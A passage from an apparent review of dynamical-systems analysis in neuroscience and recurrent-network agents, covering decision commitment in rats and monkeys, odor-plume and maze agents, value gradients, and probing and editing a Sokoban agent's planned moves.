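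The stimulation results are good evidence that these neurons belong to a network that holds a graded memory for tens of seconds. A leaky line attractor is a reasonable explanation of that memory, but the experiments have not ruled out every alternative.

### Testing fitted models on known systems

Recording too few neurons is only one source of error. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) provides simulated recordings from networks trained to store three bits, perform 15 cognitive tasks, or move a simulated arm with six muscles. Researchers can fit their models to the simulated spikes and compare the results with the original networks.

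On the three-bit task, models with three latent variables missed some of the true network's activity, while models with 64 produced activity that the network lacked. A test called cycle-consistency can detect this extra activity without access to the true network. It checks whether the latent activity can be recovered from the firing rates that the model predicts, because latent activity that can't be recovered from those rates has no support in the data.

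A third kind of error, which is harder to detect, is to confuse the effects of unknown inputs with the circuit's own dynamics. Luo and colleagues separate the two for perceptual decisions. Versteeg and colleagues fitted several models that inferred both from the three-bit recordings. Some produced latent activity almost identical to the true activity, but only those that inferred the inputs accurately had the expected fixed points. In the others, the inferred inputs resembled the stored bits, so the model could reproduce the activity without storing the bits in its own dynamics. The benchmark has no measure of input accuracy that works when the true inputs are unknown, as they usually are in animals. The distance and facing angle that Nair and colleagues supplied as inputs cover only part of what a fighting mouse senses, though models without them had similar time constants. The laser pulses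 help because the experimenters know exactly when the additional input arrives and which neurons they are targeting.

Recording every neuron of interest doesn't guarantee finding the right mechanism either. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated larval zebrafish that responds to moving patterns. They supplied the activity of all 36 modeled units and the sensory input, and a language model wrote and improved programs to predict what the units would do next. The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods on new data from the three kinds of motion used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply on a fourth kind.

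The program had replaced part of the fish's visual processing with a memory. In the true circuit, one layer of neurons responds to input from the layer before it and has no connections within itself. The program made little use of this input and had recurrent connections within the layer instead. For the hypothalamus, this kind of mistake matters most, because it makes activity maintained by an outside source look self-sustaining.

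Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with information about which connections exist, but not how strong they are. The best new program predicted the fourth kind of motion much better and correctly identified which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory. Its error was more than 30 times smaller for the effective connections and more than 5 times smaller for the response to a disturbance. A wiring diagram of the hypothalamic neurons might similarly help distinguish a recurrent circuit from a chain.

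A model can estimate a system's hidden state accurately and still get its dynamics wrong. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) tested this on the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic model of how a nerve fiber produces electrical impulses. The equations contain three hidden variables that control the flow of sodium and potassium. The researchers fitted models using only the current and voltage, then checked whether they could read the hidden variables from the models' latent states.

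In tests where the experimenter sets the voltage, the latent state and voltage together predicted the fastest variable, m, almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.992 and 0.994. Voltage alone gave 0.976, so the latent state added less than that score suggests. But when Zang and colleagues used the models to calculate how fast m was changing at the same moments, the average R² was only 0.27 with three latent variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six. Coordinates they constructed from the true equations scored 0.97 or more on the same test, so a high score was possible.

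A short time constant helps to explain the gap. If the estimate of a variable is off by e, the true equations applied to that estimate give a rate of change that is off by −e/τ, where τ is the variable's time constant. An error of 0.01 changes the rate by 0.05 per millisecond if τ is 0.2 milliseconds, but by only 0.0005 if τ is 20 milliseconds. The model's own equations add a second error, which can cancel the first or increase it. The first error would be small for the slow dimension in the hypothalamus because its time constant is so long. Its rate of change is close to zero and easy to estimate in absolute terms, but the time constant is harder to estimate because it depends on exactly how close to zero that rate is.

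## The moment of commitment in a perceptual decision

Animals often make up their minds before they move. Evidence should affect the neural state until the animal decides but not afterward, so the flow field might reveal when the decision happens. To find that moment, we have to separate the changes in the neural state that evidence causes from those the circuit produces by itself. This was difficult with the fighting mice because the experimenters knew only roughly what the mice were sensing. Luo and colleagues used a task in which the evidence consists of short clicks, so they knew exactly when each piece arrived.

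### Four possible flow fields

Many theories of how brains make such decisions build on the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain choices. It has a single decision variable, z, which starts near zero. Evidence for going right raises z, evidence for going left lowers it, and noise moves it both ways. When z reaches an upper or lower bound, the animal commits, and later evidence no longer matters. Luo and colleagues compare three flow fields that could implement something like this:

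- Two attractors, one for each choice, with a slow stretch between them. Evidence moves the state along the stretch until the flow toward one attractor takes over.
- A line attractor with a point attractor at each end. The end points represent commitment.
- A line attractor that evidence pushes the state away from at an angle, as in Mante and colleagues' trained network.

In all three, the circuit's own flow keeps the state near a one-dimensional track from the start. A fourth possibility is that this flow is weak at first and becomes strong only later, so that early on the evidence mostly determines how the state moves.

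### Separating the clicks from the circuit

A rat had to keep its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds. After 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, it began to hear random clicks from its left and right, which continued until the 1.5 seconds were up. There were about 40 clicks per second, divided between the two sides in ratios from 39:1 to 26:14. The rat then got water if it turned toward the side with more clicks.

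Luo and colleagues recorded six regions of the frontal cortex and striatum in 12 rats, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session. They analyzed only neurons whose firing reliably differed between left and right choices, typically about 10 percent of the total. To estimate the flow field they used FINDR, a latent dynamical model that Kim, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Flow-field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks*. Its main equations are

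dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

firing rates = softplus(Wz + b)

Here z consists of a few latent variables, and u indicates whether there is a left click, a right click or neither. A neural network represents F, so the flow can take almost any shape. W contains each neuron's weights, b accounts for changes in firing unrelated to the decision, and softplus is a smooth curve that keeps the firing rates positive.

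Between clicks, the state follows the autonomous flow, F(z, 0), and each click adds to that flow. Since most moments contain no click, the researchers multiply this addition by how often clicks occur at each state. Suppose the flow at some state is (0.2, 0.1) without a click and (4.2, 0.1) during a right click, so the click adds (4, 0). If a quarter of the time steps at that state contain a right click and the rest contain no click, the input's average contribution is (1, 0), which is more than four times as large as the autonomous flow.

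The results matched the fourth possibility. Early in the trial, the autonomous flow was slow in every direction, and the clicks drove most of the state's motion. For about a third of a second, the state's average trajectories ran almost straight along the direction in which the clicks pushed it. Farther out, the autonomous flow was faster than the click-driven motion and pointed in a very different direction, so the state turned and continued largely regardless of new clicks.

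Luo and colleagues also fitted a version of the model that restricted F to a nine-parameter formula covering the first three hypotheses. The unrestricted model, FINDR, predicted the average activity on new trials better across 27 sessions. An angled line attractor can also produce curved average trajectories, but they turn too early because the circuit pulls the state back as soon as it leaves the line. The restricted model was an imperfect test of the hypotheses, because the version that best fitted the recordings failed to recover a line attractor from simulated data. A version with a stronger pull toward the line also did worse than FINDR on the recordings.

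"Autonomous" here means only that the motion does not depend on the clicks. Motion driven by input from an unrecorded region would also look autonomous, and Luo and colleagues suggest that a signal from the midbrain might trigger the change.

### Dating the commitment on single trials

To find out when the change happens on each trial, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model. It is a drift diffusion model with a single z and bounds at B and −B, but each neuron has one weight before commitment and another after it:

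firing rate = softplus(w₁z + b) while z is between the bounds

firing rate = softplus(w₂z + b) once z reaches a bound

Then z stays at the bound, and all the neurons switch weights together. A neuron with equal weights ramps up or down until commitment and then levels off. If w₁ is zero, the neuron's firing does not reflect the choice until commitment, when it suddenly steps up or down. Neuroscientists have long debated whether decision neurons ramp or step, and in this model both can result from the same event.

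The model calculates the probability that z has reached a bound, given the clicks, the spikes and the rat's eventual choice. Luo and colleagues place the commitment at the moment this probability exceeds 0.8, and call it the neurally inferred time of commitment, or nTc. They found an nTc in about 35 percent of trials. Its timing varied widely relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, and it sometimes came more than a second before the movement. According to the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*, the shift itself takes a few tens of milliseconds.

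Averaging over trials hides such an abrupt event. Suppose that on every trial the state moves right at speed 1 until the commitment time, then turns and moves straight up at speed 1. If commitment times are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average position at time t is

(t − t²/2, t²/2)

The average trajectory is a smooth arc, even though every trial has a sharp corner. The smoothly curved average trajectories in many decision studies could arise the same way.

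If nTc marks commitment, clicks after it should not affect the choice. To test this, the researchers took the trials with at least 0.2 seconds of clicks both before and after nTc, which left 9,397 of 55,057. They then estimated how much the clicks at each moment influenced the choice. The influence dropped abruptly to about zero after nTc. When they aligned the trials to the start of the clicks instead, the influence changed smoothly. As the model predicts, rats were also less accurate on trials without an identifiable nTc, and nTc was easier to identify when the evidence was strong.

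This is good evidence because it links an event in the neural activity to a change in how the rat uses evidence. But it is somewhat circular, because the model uses the clicks and the choice to estimate nTc. If a rat goes right despite a late burst of left clicks, the model can account for this with an early commitment. It may therefore be more likely to detect commitment on trials where late clicks opposed the choice, which would make late clicks seem less influential. The effect is probably small, since adding the spikes makes the estimate far more precise than using the clicks and choice alone. Estimating nTc from spikes alone would avoid the problem.

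Luo and colleagues showed that the rats need the dorsomedial frontal cortex for the task, but this doesn't test the flow field. Testing it would require pushing the neural state shortly before and after nTc to see whether the same push changes the choice only when it comes before nTc.

### A change across the brain

In *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025) looked for the same event in many regions at once. They implanted eight probes in each of three rats and recorded a median of 2,888 units from 19 regions per session. For each region, they used a weighted sum of firing rates to estimate, moment by moment, which choice the rat was heading toward.

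In five sessions, they repeated 54 fixed click sequences, so they could compare trials with the same clicks and the same choice. Even among these matched trials, the estimates fluctuated widely, and a single variable dominated the fluctuations across regions. If several regions had been forming separate decisions, their fluctuations should have been more independent.

The researchers estimated nTc from primary motor cortex and found that activity changed across the brain at that time. *Widely distributed brain areas sync to orchestrate decisions in rodents*, an article in The Transmitter about an earlier version of the study, reports that correlations between regions largely disappeared and the choice became no easier to predict. The change appeared earliest in primary motor cortex, so some of the autonomous flow in other regions might be input from there. In the same article, the neuroscientist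 Matteo Carandini cautioned that the study had only three rats and that small, unseen movements could have masked the decision signals.

### A landscape with a single barrier

Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) reached a simpler description of a different task in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*. Two monkeys, T and O, saw a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched the target of the more common color as soon as they were ready. The researchers modeled activity in the dorsal premotor cortex, up to the moment the hand moved, with one latent variable x:

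dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t)

firing rate of neuron i = fᵢ(x)

The state x drifts toward lower values of the potential Φ while the random noise ξ jostles it, and D sets the pace of both motions. The trial ends when x reaches −1 or 1, which represent the two choices. Genkin and colleagues inferred Φ, the starting states, D and each neuron's tuning curve fᵢ from the spikes, without choosing their shapes in advance.

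The state usually started near the top of a slope leading down to the correct choice. A single barrier separated the state from the wrong choice. The top of the barrier is an unstable fixed point, the one-dimensional counterpart of the saddle between two attractors. An error occurs when noise carries the state over the barrier.

The shape of the landscape determines how often this happens. If the correct choice is at 1, the probability of reaching it first from a starting state x₀ is

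∫ e^Φ dx from −1 to x₀, divided by ∫ e^Φ dx from −1 to 1

For example, let Φ = −a|x + 0.3|, which puts the barrier at −0.3, and let x₀ = 0. The state reaches the correct choice 72 percent of the time if a = 2 and 85 percent if a = 4. The steeper landscape also produces faster decisions. D does not appear in the formula, so it has no effect on accuracy, but doubling it halves all decision times. Genkin and colleagues found steeper slopes and higher barriers for easy checkerboards than for hard ones, which fits the monkeys' faster and more accurate choices on the easy ones.

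They first fitted each neuron separately. The fit succeeded for 184 of 216 neurons, and 168 of these had a single barrier in all four combinations of correct side and difficulty. They then fitted groups of simultaneously recorded neurons with one shared x. This worked in 24 of 30 sessions, and 22 of those had a single barrier throughout. Sharing x did not worsen spike predictions overall and improved them in monkey T, which suggests that the neurons follow a common variable.

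The researchers fitted the models without using the monkeys' choices. To predict a choice, they inferred the path of x from the spikes and noted which end it reached. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, for which chance is 50 percent.

| Model | Monkey T | Monkey O |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 68.7% | 59.2% |
| Populations | 89.9% | 73.2% |

Both kinds of model did better than logistic regression decoders trained directly on the choices. Monkey O's neurons were less selective for the choice, which may explain some of the gap between the monkeys. The predictions use activity up to when the hand moves, so they show that x reflects the choice but not how early the choice could be predicted. The model treats reaching an end as the start of the movement, so it cannot represent a hidden commitment followed by a wait. Crossing the barrier isn't a commitment either, because noise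 can carry the state back.

### One curved dimension or two

| Assumption | FINDR, in rats | Potential model, in monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | Two were enough | One |
| Stimulus | Separate input for each click | Separate potential for each type of stimulus |
| Noise | Gaussian, with its own strength in each dimension | Gaussian, with a single strength |
| Link to firing | Weighted sum passed through a fixed rising curve | Freely shaped curve for each neuron |
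| End of the decision period | Set by the experimenter | Set by the state reaching a boundary |

The number of latent variables a model needs depends partly on how it maps them to firing rates. Suppose one neuron's rate follows x and another's follows x², so their joint activity moves along a parabola. The monkey model can describe this with one variable and two tuning curves. FINDR needs two variables, because with one, each neuron's rate could only rise or only fall as the variable increased. FINDR fitted significantly better with two dimensions than with one in 21 of 27 sessions, but this alone doesn't rule out a curved one-dimensional path. Genkin and colleagues argue that such a path also explains other studies' finding that the direction encoding a choice rotates during a trial.

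Luo and colleagues reply that single trials in the rats spread out over the plane instead of following a curve. But the two accounts have a lot in common. The rats' average path has an unstable point in the middle, and the autonomous flow gets stronger toward both ends, much as it does on the two sides of a barrier. The model used to date commitment also has only one decision variable, z. Switching the model's weights amounts to giving each neuron a tuning curve that jumps when z reaches a bound.

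They differ most in how they treat the stimulus. A checkerboard doesn't change during a trial, so the potential combines the stimulus's influence with the circuit's own flow. A slope toward the correct choice could come from either. But a constant push could not create a barrier by itself, because the flow points in opposite directions on the barrier's two sides. The barrier is therefore evidence that the motion depends on the current state, but it does not show when the circuit's own flow takes over from the input.

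The findings come from different species, brain regions and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. A monkey that is allowed to respond immediately has less reason to commit and then wait. It is still unclear whether activity away from the curved path affects the decision. Fitting both models to the same recordings would help answer this, but Luo and colleagues point out that the potential method cannot yet handle evidence that arrives over time.

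Even a correct flow field would not identify the circuit behind it. Kim, Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues (2026) show why in *Identifying Connectivity Distributions from Neural Dynamics Using Flows*, using large low-rank networks. With one latent variable and no input, the flow is proportional to

−z + average of nφ(mz)

where m is how strongly z drives a neuron, φ is the neuron's response curve, and n is how strongly the neuron feeds back into z. Only the average n for each value of m matters. If every neuron with m = 1 has n = 1, the flow is the same as if half of them had n = 0 and half had n = 2. In a simulation, two networks with differently distributed connections but the same averages produced the same four attractors. Recordings of activity can reveal m under suitable conditions, but they leave much of n undetermined. The researchers applied their method to recordings from rat frontal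 cortex during decisions, and suggest that perturbations or known biological constraints could narrow down the remaining possibilities.

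## Agents that search and forage

In most of the tasks so far, nothing the network did could change its input. The dots kept moving and the clicks kept coming whatever the monkey or rat was about to choose. A searching agent is different, because each step it takes determines what it senses next. To analyze it we need the state of the environment, s_t, as well as the network's hidden state, h_t:

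h_(t+1) = f(h_t, o_t)

s_(t+1) = g(s_t, a_t)

The observation o_t depends on s_t, and the action a_t depends on h_t. The dynamical system is therefore the agent and its environment together, with joint state (s_t, h_t).

Suppose s is an agent's distance to one side of an odor trail, and h is a running average of recent distances that the agent uses to steer back:

s → s − kh

h → 0.5h + 0.5s

If we freeze s at 1, as a fixed-point search would, h settles at 1, halving the remaining gap at every step, and the network looks like a short memory that doesn't oscillate. But when k is above 1/8, the joint system has a pair of complex eigenvalues with absolute value √(0.5 + 0.5k). With k = 0.5 this is 0.87, so the agent weaves across the trail in shrinking swings until it settles on it. With k = 1.2 it is 1.05, and the swings grow by about 5 percent per step. If the agent has a top speed, the growth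 eventually stops and the weaving continues indefinitely. The state never comes to rest at the frozen-input fixed point, because s keeps changing. We can't predict the weaving from the network's update rule alone, because k describes how actions affect the world.

### Following an odor plume

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find the source of a simulated smell. The source releases puffs that drift downwind and spread out, so an agent smells them only now and then. Every 0.04 seconds, the agent receives the local odor concentration and the wind velocity relative to its own body, then chooses how sharply to turn and how far to move. Its recurrent part is a vanilla RNN with 64 units.

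Singh and colleagues trained 14 agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Each agent earned a large reward for reaching the source and small ones for getting closer, with penalties for taking a long time or straying far from the plume. They analyzed the best five agents.

The agents behaved in three ways, depending roughly on how long ago they last smelled the odor. When odor encounters were less than half a second apart, the agents tracked the plume, flying straight up it or skimming in and out of its edge. After about half a second without odor, they made large movements, usually across the wind. After more than a second or so, they were "lost" and flew in spirals or oscillations. Unlike the networks that switch tasks in response to a rule input, these agents received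 no cue to change behavior, so they had to rely on memory.

Five to eight dimensions accounted for 90 percent of the variance in the hidden state. In those dimensions, the researchers found four quantities that the agent could not get from a single observation: its heading relative to the ground, the time since it last met the odor, and running averages of odor concentration and of odor encounters. The concentration average covered about 0.3 seconds and fitted the activity well (R² = 0.91). The encounter average covered about 1.9 seconds and fitted less well (R² = 0.59).

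A separate classifier predicted the agents' actions 10 to 18 percentage points more accurately when it received these four quantities as well as the current observation. Time since the last encounter was always one of its two most useful inputs. This is good evidence that the agents' behavior depends on their recent history in roughly this way. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because nobody altered the stored time to see whether an agent would give up earlier or later.

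An earlier version of the study, *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), also measured how long the changes in activity took. In four of the five agents, activity took longer to reach its "lost" region after the agent left the plume than to reach its "tracking" region after the agent entered it. Flies show a similar asymmetry. This makes sense because one whiff shows that the agent is in the plume, while a short gap may only be the space between two puffs.

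### Activity without fixed points

The hidden state moved through a funnel-shaped region during tracking and around an approximate limit cycle while the agent was lost. In between, it crossed a region with no clear shape. Four of the five agents showed this arrangement. Singh and colleagues found no fixed points and concluded that existing fixed-point tools don't apply to such activity.

However, at least one fixed point must exist for any constant input. Each unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so the update maps a 64-dimensional cube continuously into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem such a map leaves at least one state unchanged. The search must therefore have missed these fixed points, perhaps because they lie far from the states the network visits. They may matter little for an agent whose input changes 25 times a second.

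The cycle in the lost state is also hard to interpret. As an agent flies in circles, the wind direction it senses rotates around its body, and this rhythmic input could drive the hidden state in a loop. Alternatively, the network may generate the rhythm itself and steer the agent in circles. Holding the input constant would help distinguish these explanations, because the cycle would continue only if the network generates it.

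The researchers trained feedforward networks that received the last 2 to 12 observations to measure how much memory the task requires. The recurrent agents outperformed them in every wind condition, especially the hardest ones. Longer histories helped the feedforward networks most when the wind changed direction or the puffs were sparse. Singh and colleagues conclude that less than half a second of memory may be enough in a steady wind, but not in a shifting one.

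When the wind shifts, its current direction is misleading because the odor already in the air still lies along the old path. After a 45-degree shift, the agents on average flew along the plume's center line, at about 45 degrees to the wind. Most of the network's time constants were still under 12 steps, or about half a second. Each agent had only one or two much longer ones, the longest of which were between 57 and 117 steps.

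### Cycles in mazes and games

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report limit cycles in a much wider range of agents. They trained vanilla RNNs, GRUs and Mamba models, some with PPO and others with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favor those that perform better. The tasks were mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent sees only the 3-by-3 area around it, and video games from the Procgen collection, which have randomly generated levels.

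An agent plays the same maze or level several times in a row. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts. After a few attempts it usually settles on one route and repeats it. Its position then traces a loop, closed by the jump back to the start. The hidden state also returns to where it was, but without a jump.

Li and colleagues tested whether these loops attract nearby states by running pairs of simulations from almost identical states. They averaged ln(δ_(t+1)/δ_t) over 1,000 steps, where δ is the distance between the two runs. A negative average means the runs converge. The averages were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for untrained ones.

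They also report that the eigenvalues of an approximate Jacobian indicated decay at each of 50 steps around one maze agent's loop. This is weaker evidence than following pairs of complete runs, because a sequence of individually stable steps can still amplify a displacement. For example, the matrices with rows (0, 2), (0, 0) and (0, 0), (2, 0) have only zero eigenvalues, but applying one after the other can make a displacement four times larger.

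A repeated route can by itself produce a closed loop in the hidden state, because the agent's observations repeat too. If every step of the network shrinks the distance between two hidden states to at most 90 percent of its previous value, a 50-step loop shrinks it to at most about 0.5 percent. The network therefore ends up on the same cycle from any starting state. Li and colleagues prove this for any region where the network contracts in this way. As we saw, the effect of a Mamba layer's starting state always fades under a fixed sequence of inputs, so a repeating input puts even an untrained layer into a cycle.

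The harder requirement is that the cycle keeps itself going, meaning that the network produces the actions that lead to those same observations. To check this, the researchers used a filter:

1. Record the observations and actions from one run of a settled route.
2. Start the network in 100,000 random hidden states and feed each one the recorded observations, over and over, for 1,000 steps.
3. Keep the states that return almost exactly to where they were after one more run of the route. The remaining gap was about 0.00001.
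4. Keep only the cycles that produce the recorded action at every step.

In the illustrated GRU, most of the cycles failed the last test. They were stable under the recorded input, but an agent on one of them would have acted differently and left the route. The successful cycles formed a few tight clusters, which is good evidence that training produced cycles that fit the task. It also means that the GRU did not contract everywhere. A network that did would have only one cycle for each repeated input, so it could retain nothing of what happened before the repetition began.

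### Disturbing the cycle and transplanting it

Li and colleagues added random noise to the agent's hidden state at one moment. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to its cycle. In Bossfight and Bigfish, it wandered for much longer and only sometimes settled down again. In these two games, the agent must constantly react to moving enemies or fish, so its observations rarely repeat.

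The paper describes the observations in these tests as otherwise unchanged, so the recoveries mainly measure how fast the network forgets a disturbance. It also illustrates a recovery after a disturbance to the environment, which tests the whole loop between the network and its environment.

The researchers then examined how the cycles relate to the routes. They drew each route as a blurred line on a grid, so that similar routes gave similar images, and represented each cycle by the average of its hidden states, which captures the cycle's location in state space but not its shape. Across pairs of routes, the distance between the images correlated with the distance between the cycles at 0.95 for a Mamba agent in mazes. In the game Jumper, the correlation was 0.85 for a Mamba agent and 0.75 for a GRU agent. Using canonical correlation analysis, which finds matching directions in two datasets,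 the researchers also identified ten pairs with correlations above 0.7.

Part of this match could come from the input, because similar routes pass through similar surroundings, and similar observations push a network into similar states. The control experiment used random hidden states chosen to produce the right actions, and its correlations fell sharply after three dimensions. But those states did not respond to observations, so feeding the same observations to an untrained recurrent network would be a stricter control.

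The best evidence that the hidden state matters comes from transplanting it in the maze GRU. An agent new to a maze typically needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when the researchers started it with a hidden state from an established cycle. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the directions most strongly correlated with the route and randomized the rest, but about 250 when they randomized just those directions. These directions therefore carry what the agent has learned about the maze.

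Li and colleagues also suggest that the cycles explain why recurrent agents cope well with new situations, but they did not test this. One way to test it would be to weaken the cycles and measure performance on new levels. Their tasks also favor cycles, because the agent keeps returning to the start of the same level. They acknowledge that agents may work differently in tasks without such repetition.

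### The effect of learning from rewards

Agents usually learn from rewards, while most of the earlier networks learned from correct answers. Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, compared the two kinds of training on a version of Mante and colleagues' task. They trained networks of 250 rectified units with either PPO or supervised learning, stopping each network at 95 percent accuracy.

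To find the attractors, the researchers left the stimulus on for much longer than in a normal trial. The supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed point. Many of the reward-trained networks, especially when the evidence was weak, settled into a quasi-periodic oscillation, which never repeats exactly. For the decision itself, the reward-trained networks used two fixed points, one for each choice. Starting with a wider spread of random weights made oscillations much more common after reinforcement learning but had little effect after supervised learning.

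The agent's actions don't affect the stimuli in this task, so the difference has to come from training rather than from feedback through the environment. But the two procedures differ in more than the use of rewards. High learning rates favored limit cycles in Kurtkaya and colleagues' networks, so varying the learning rate under both procedures would be useful. A normal trial may also end before the network gets near the oscillation. Kononov and colleagues believe the oscillations help integrate ambiguous evidence, but they note that nobody has yet tested this by suppressing them.

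*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) reports that identical RNN architectures had different learning dynamics depending on whether their actions affected their input during training, even when they reached the same final solution.

### Predicting where a forager will go

An agent that returns directly to a food patch it found long ago seems to be pursuing a goal. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents in ForageWorld, a 96-by-96 grid with lakes, predators, and food patches that run out and slowly refill. The agent sees an area of 9 by 11 cells and earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Each new life begins in an unfamiliar arena. The agent's recurrent core is a 512-unit GRU trained with PPO.

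The agents first explored in loops that began and ended at the starting point, then moved fairly directly between patches they had already found. They preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food and met fewer predators. Agents without recurrence did much worse. The agents therefore remember a good deal about the arena, although they may have preferred recently visited patches partly because these tend to be close by.

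The evidence for planning comes from a linear decoder that used the agent's current hidden state to estimate the distance and direction from its present position to its position some steps later. The estimates were better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, and equally far into the past. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret this as implicit planning, since the agent has no separate model of the world to simulate the future with.

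But a future position can be predictable without a plan. An agent 40 cells east of the center is only about 8 cells from the edge, so it will probably be farther west in 100 steps. A decoder given only the current position could use this. The study's chance level came from the agent's average displacement per step, which doesn't take the current position into account. Comparing the hidden-state decoder with one that receives the agent's position, heading and recent path would show how much the hidden state adds.

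The agents learned from rewards and were also trained to output their own position relative to the starting point. When agents were trained on rewards alone, the decoder did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The researchers did not test whether altering the decoded future position would change where the agent went.

In a later article of the same name, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) acknowledge that behavior alone can hardly show how an agent chooses its actions. An agent walking toward food might have planned its route, be deciding at each step from memory, or be following a simple rule.

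### Value gradients

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) proposes that a recurrent agent's hidden state needs to represent only the part of a belief that the best action depends on. A belief assigns a probability to each possible state of the environment, and researchers often assume that the hidden state approximates the whole belief. In control theory, the part needed for choosing the best action is the co-state, the gradient of the value function, which measures how much the expected future cost would change if the current state changed slightly.

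Suppose an agent controls its speed u along a line, so dx/dt = u, and at each moment pays ½(x − g)² for being away from a target g and ½u² for effort. The lowest possible future cost from x is V = ½(x − g)². The co-state is

λ = dV/dx = x − g

and the best action is u = −λ. If the agent is unsure where it is, the best action uses its average estimate of x in the same formula. The hidden state can therefore leave out how uncertain that estimate is. Leeftink and colleagues regard the two accounts as nested, because the agent still has to estimate its state in order to calculate the gradient.

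They also show that, under suitable conditions, a network can reproduce the co-state exactly if its update is linear in the hidden state apart from an added term, as in Mamba. GRUs and LSTMs are not in this class. To test whether training produces co-states, they simulated an oscillating system that the agent has to bring to rest while observing only one of its two variables. They calculated the optimal co-states separately and tried to predict them from each network's hidden state.

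The co-state depends on the state, so a network that tracked only the state would also score well. Predicting the co-state linearly from the true state gave an R² of 0.87. Of six architectures trained on reward alone, only S6, the recurrent layer used in Mamba, clearly exceeded the corresponding baseline for the states it visited, but only by 0.05. Even that margin might arise because the network encodes the state nonlinearly, not because it encodes a co-state.

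The researchers then added a training objective that pushes the hidden state toward the value gradient estimated by a second network. The GRU's score rose from 0.87 to 0.95, even though the GRU is outside the class of networks that can represent co-states exactly. The same objective improved GRU, LSTM and S6 agents that controlled simulated humanoid robots, though S6 only slightly. Teaching a recurrent agent the value gradient is therefore useful, but these results give little reason to expect agents trained on reward alone to represent it.

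Even a perfect value gradient would not necessarily identify the goal. In the example, λ = −3 both for an agent at 2 with a target at 5 and for an agent at 7 with a target at 10. The hidden state could encode which way to go and how hard to push without encoding the target's location.

### A goal or a habit

These studies explain memory and changes in behavior fairly well. We know roughly what the odor-tracking agents remember and for how long, and the maze transplant shows that the hidden state contains what an agent has learned about its maze. The studies explain much less about goals. The transplanted state might store the goal's location, or only which way to turn at each point along the route.

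A change to the transplant experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose an agent has learned to get from (0, 0) to a goal at (3, 2) by going right three times and up twice. We then give its hidden state to a copy that starts at (0, 3) in the same maze, where the local view is the same. If the state stores a sequence of moves, the copy will head for (3, 5). If it stores the goal's location and the agent can tell where it now is, the copy should go right three times and down once.

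The agent might still reach the goal by reacting to familiar surroundings, so a second step is needed. We can train it in the same maze with the goal in either of two places, and find the part of the hidden state that differs between them. We then replace that part with its value for the other goal while the agent is somewhere off both usual routes. If that part represents the goal, the agent should take a suitable new path to the other location, and should find a detour if we block that path. Changing an equally large but unrelated part of the hidden state should not redirect the agent.

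Passing this test would show that the agent uses a stored goal, but it might still be choosing each move as it goes. To show that it plans, researchers would have to find future moves in the hidden state and change them, as others have done with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

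## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

Researchers have found the planned moves of a Sokoban-playing agent in its hidden state, changed them, and seen the agent carry out the changed plan. In this puzzle game, the player moves around a grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and unless the corner is a target, the level can't be solved. Pushing each box to the nearest target often blocks the way for another, so a good player has to look ahead.

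The agent is a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), a design from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose units form a grid that matches the board. Its connections are kernels, here three squares by three, that apply the same weights around every square. The most studied version has three layers and runs all of them for three rounds, called ticks, before each move.

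Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a recurrent network on 10-by-10 boards using only rewards: 10 for solving the level, 1 for each box placed on a target, −1 for each box taken off one, and −0.1 for every step. They gave it no planning procedure. It solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels and 77 percent of a harder set.

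### Reading the plan and changing it

Taufeeque and colleagues read the plan with probes, which are linear models that predict a label from a network's activity. For each square, their box probe predicts which way a box will next leave it, if one ever does. On hard levels it reached an F1 score of 86.4 percent, and it predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A similar probe for the agent's own steps reached 72.3 percent.

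As with the foraging agents, a future position can be predictable without a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by training similar probes on the activity of their own DRC agent and another set on the board alone. The probes trained on activity did far better, so the network had computed something that a linear probe can't get from the layout.

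Changing the plan is a stronger test. Taufeeque and colleagues adjusted the activity at a square until the probe predicted a different direction, then checked whether the box or the agent went that way. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, using 200 levels to test the agent's route and 200 to test a box's. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

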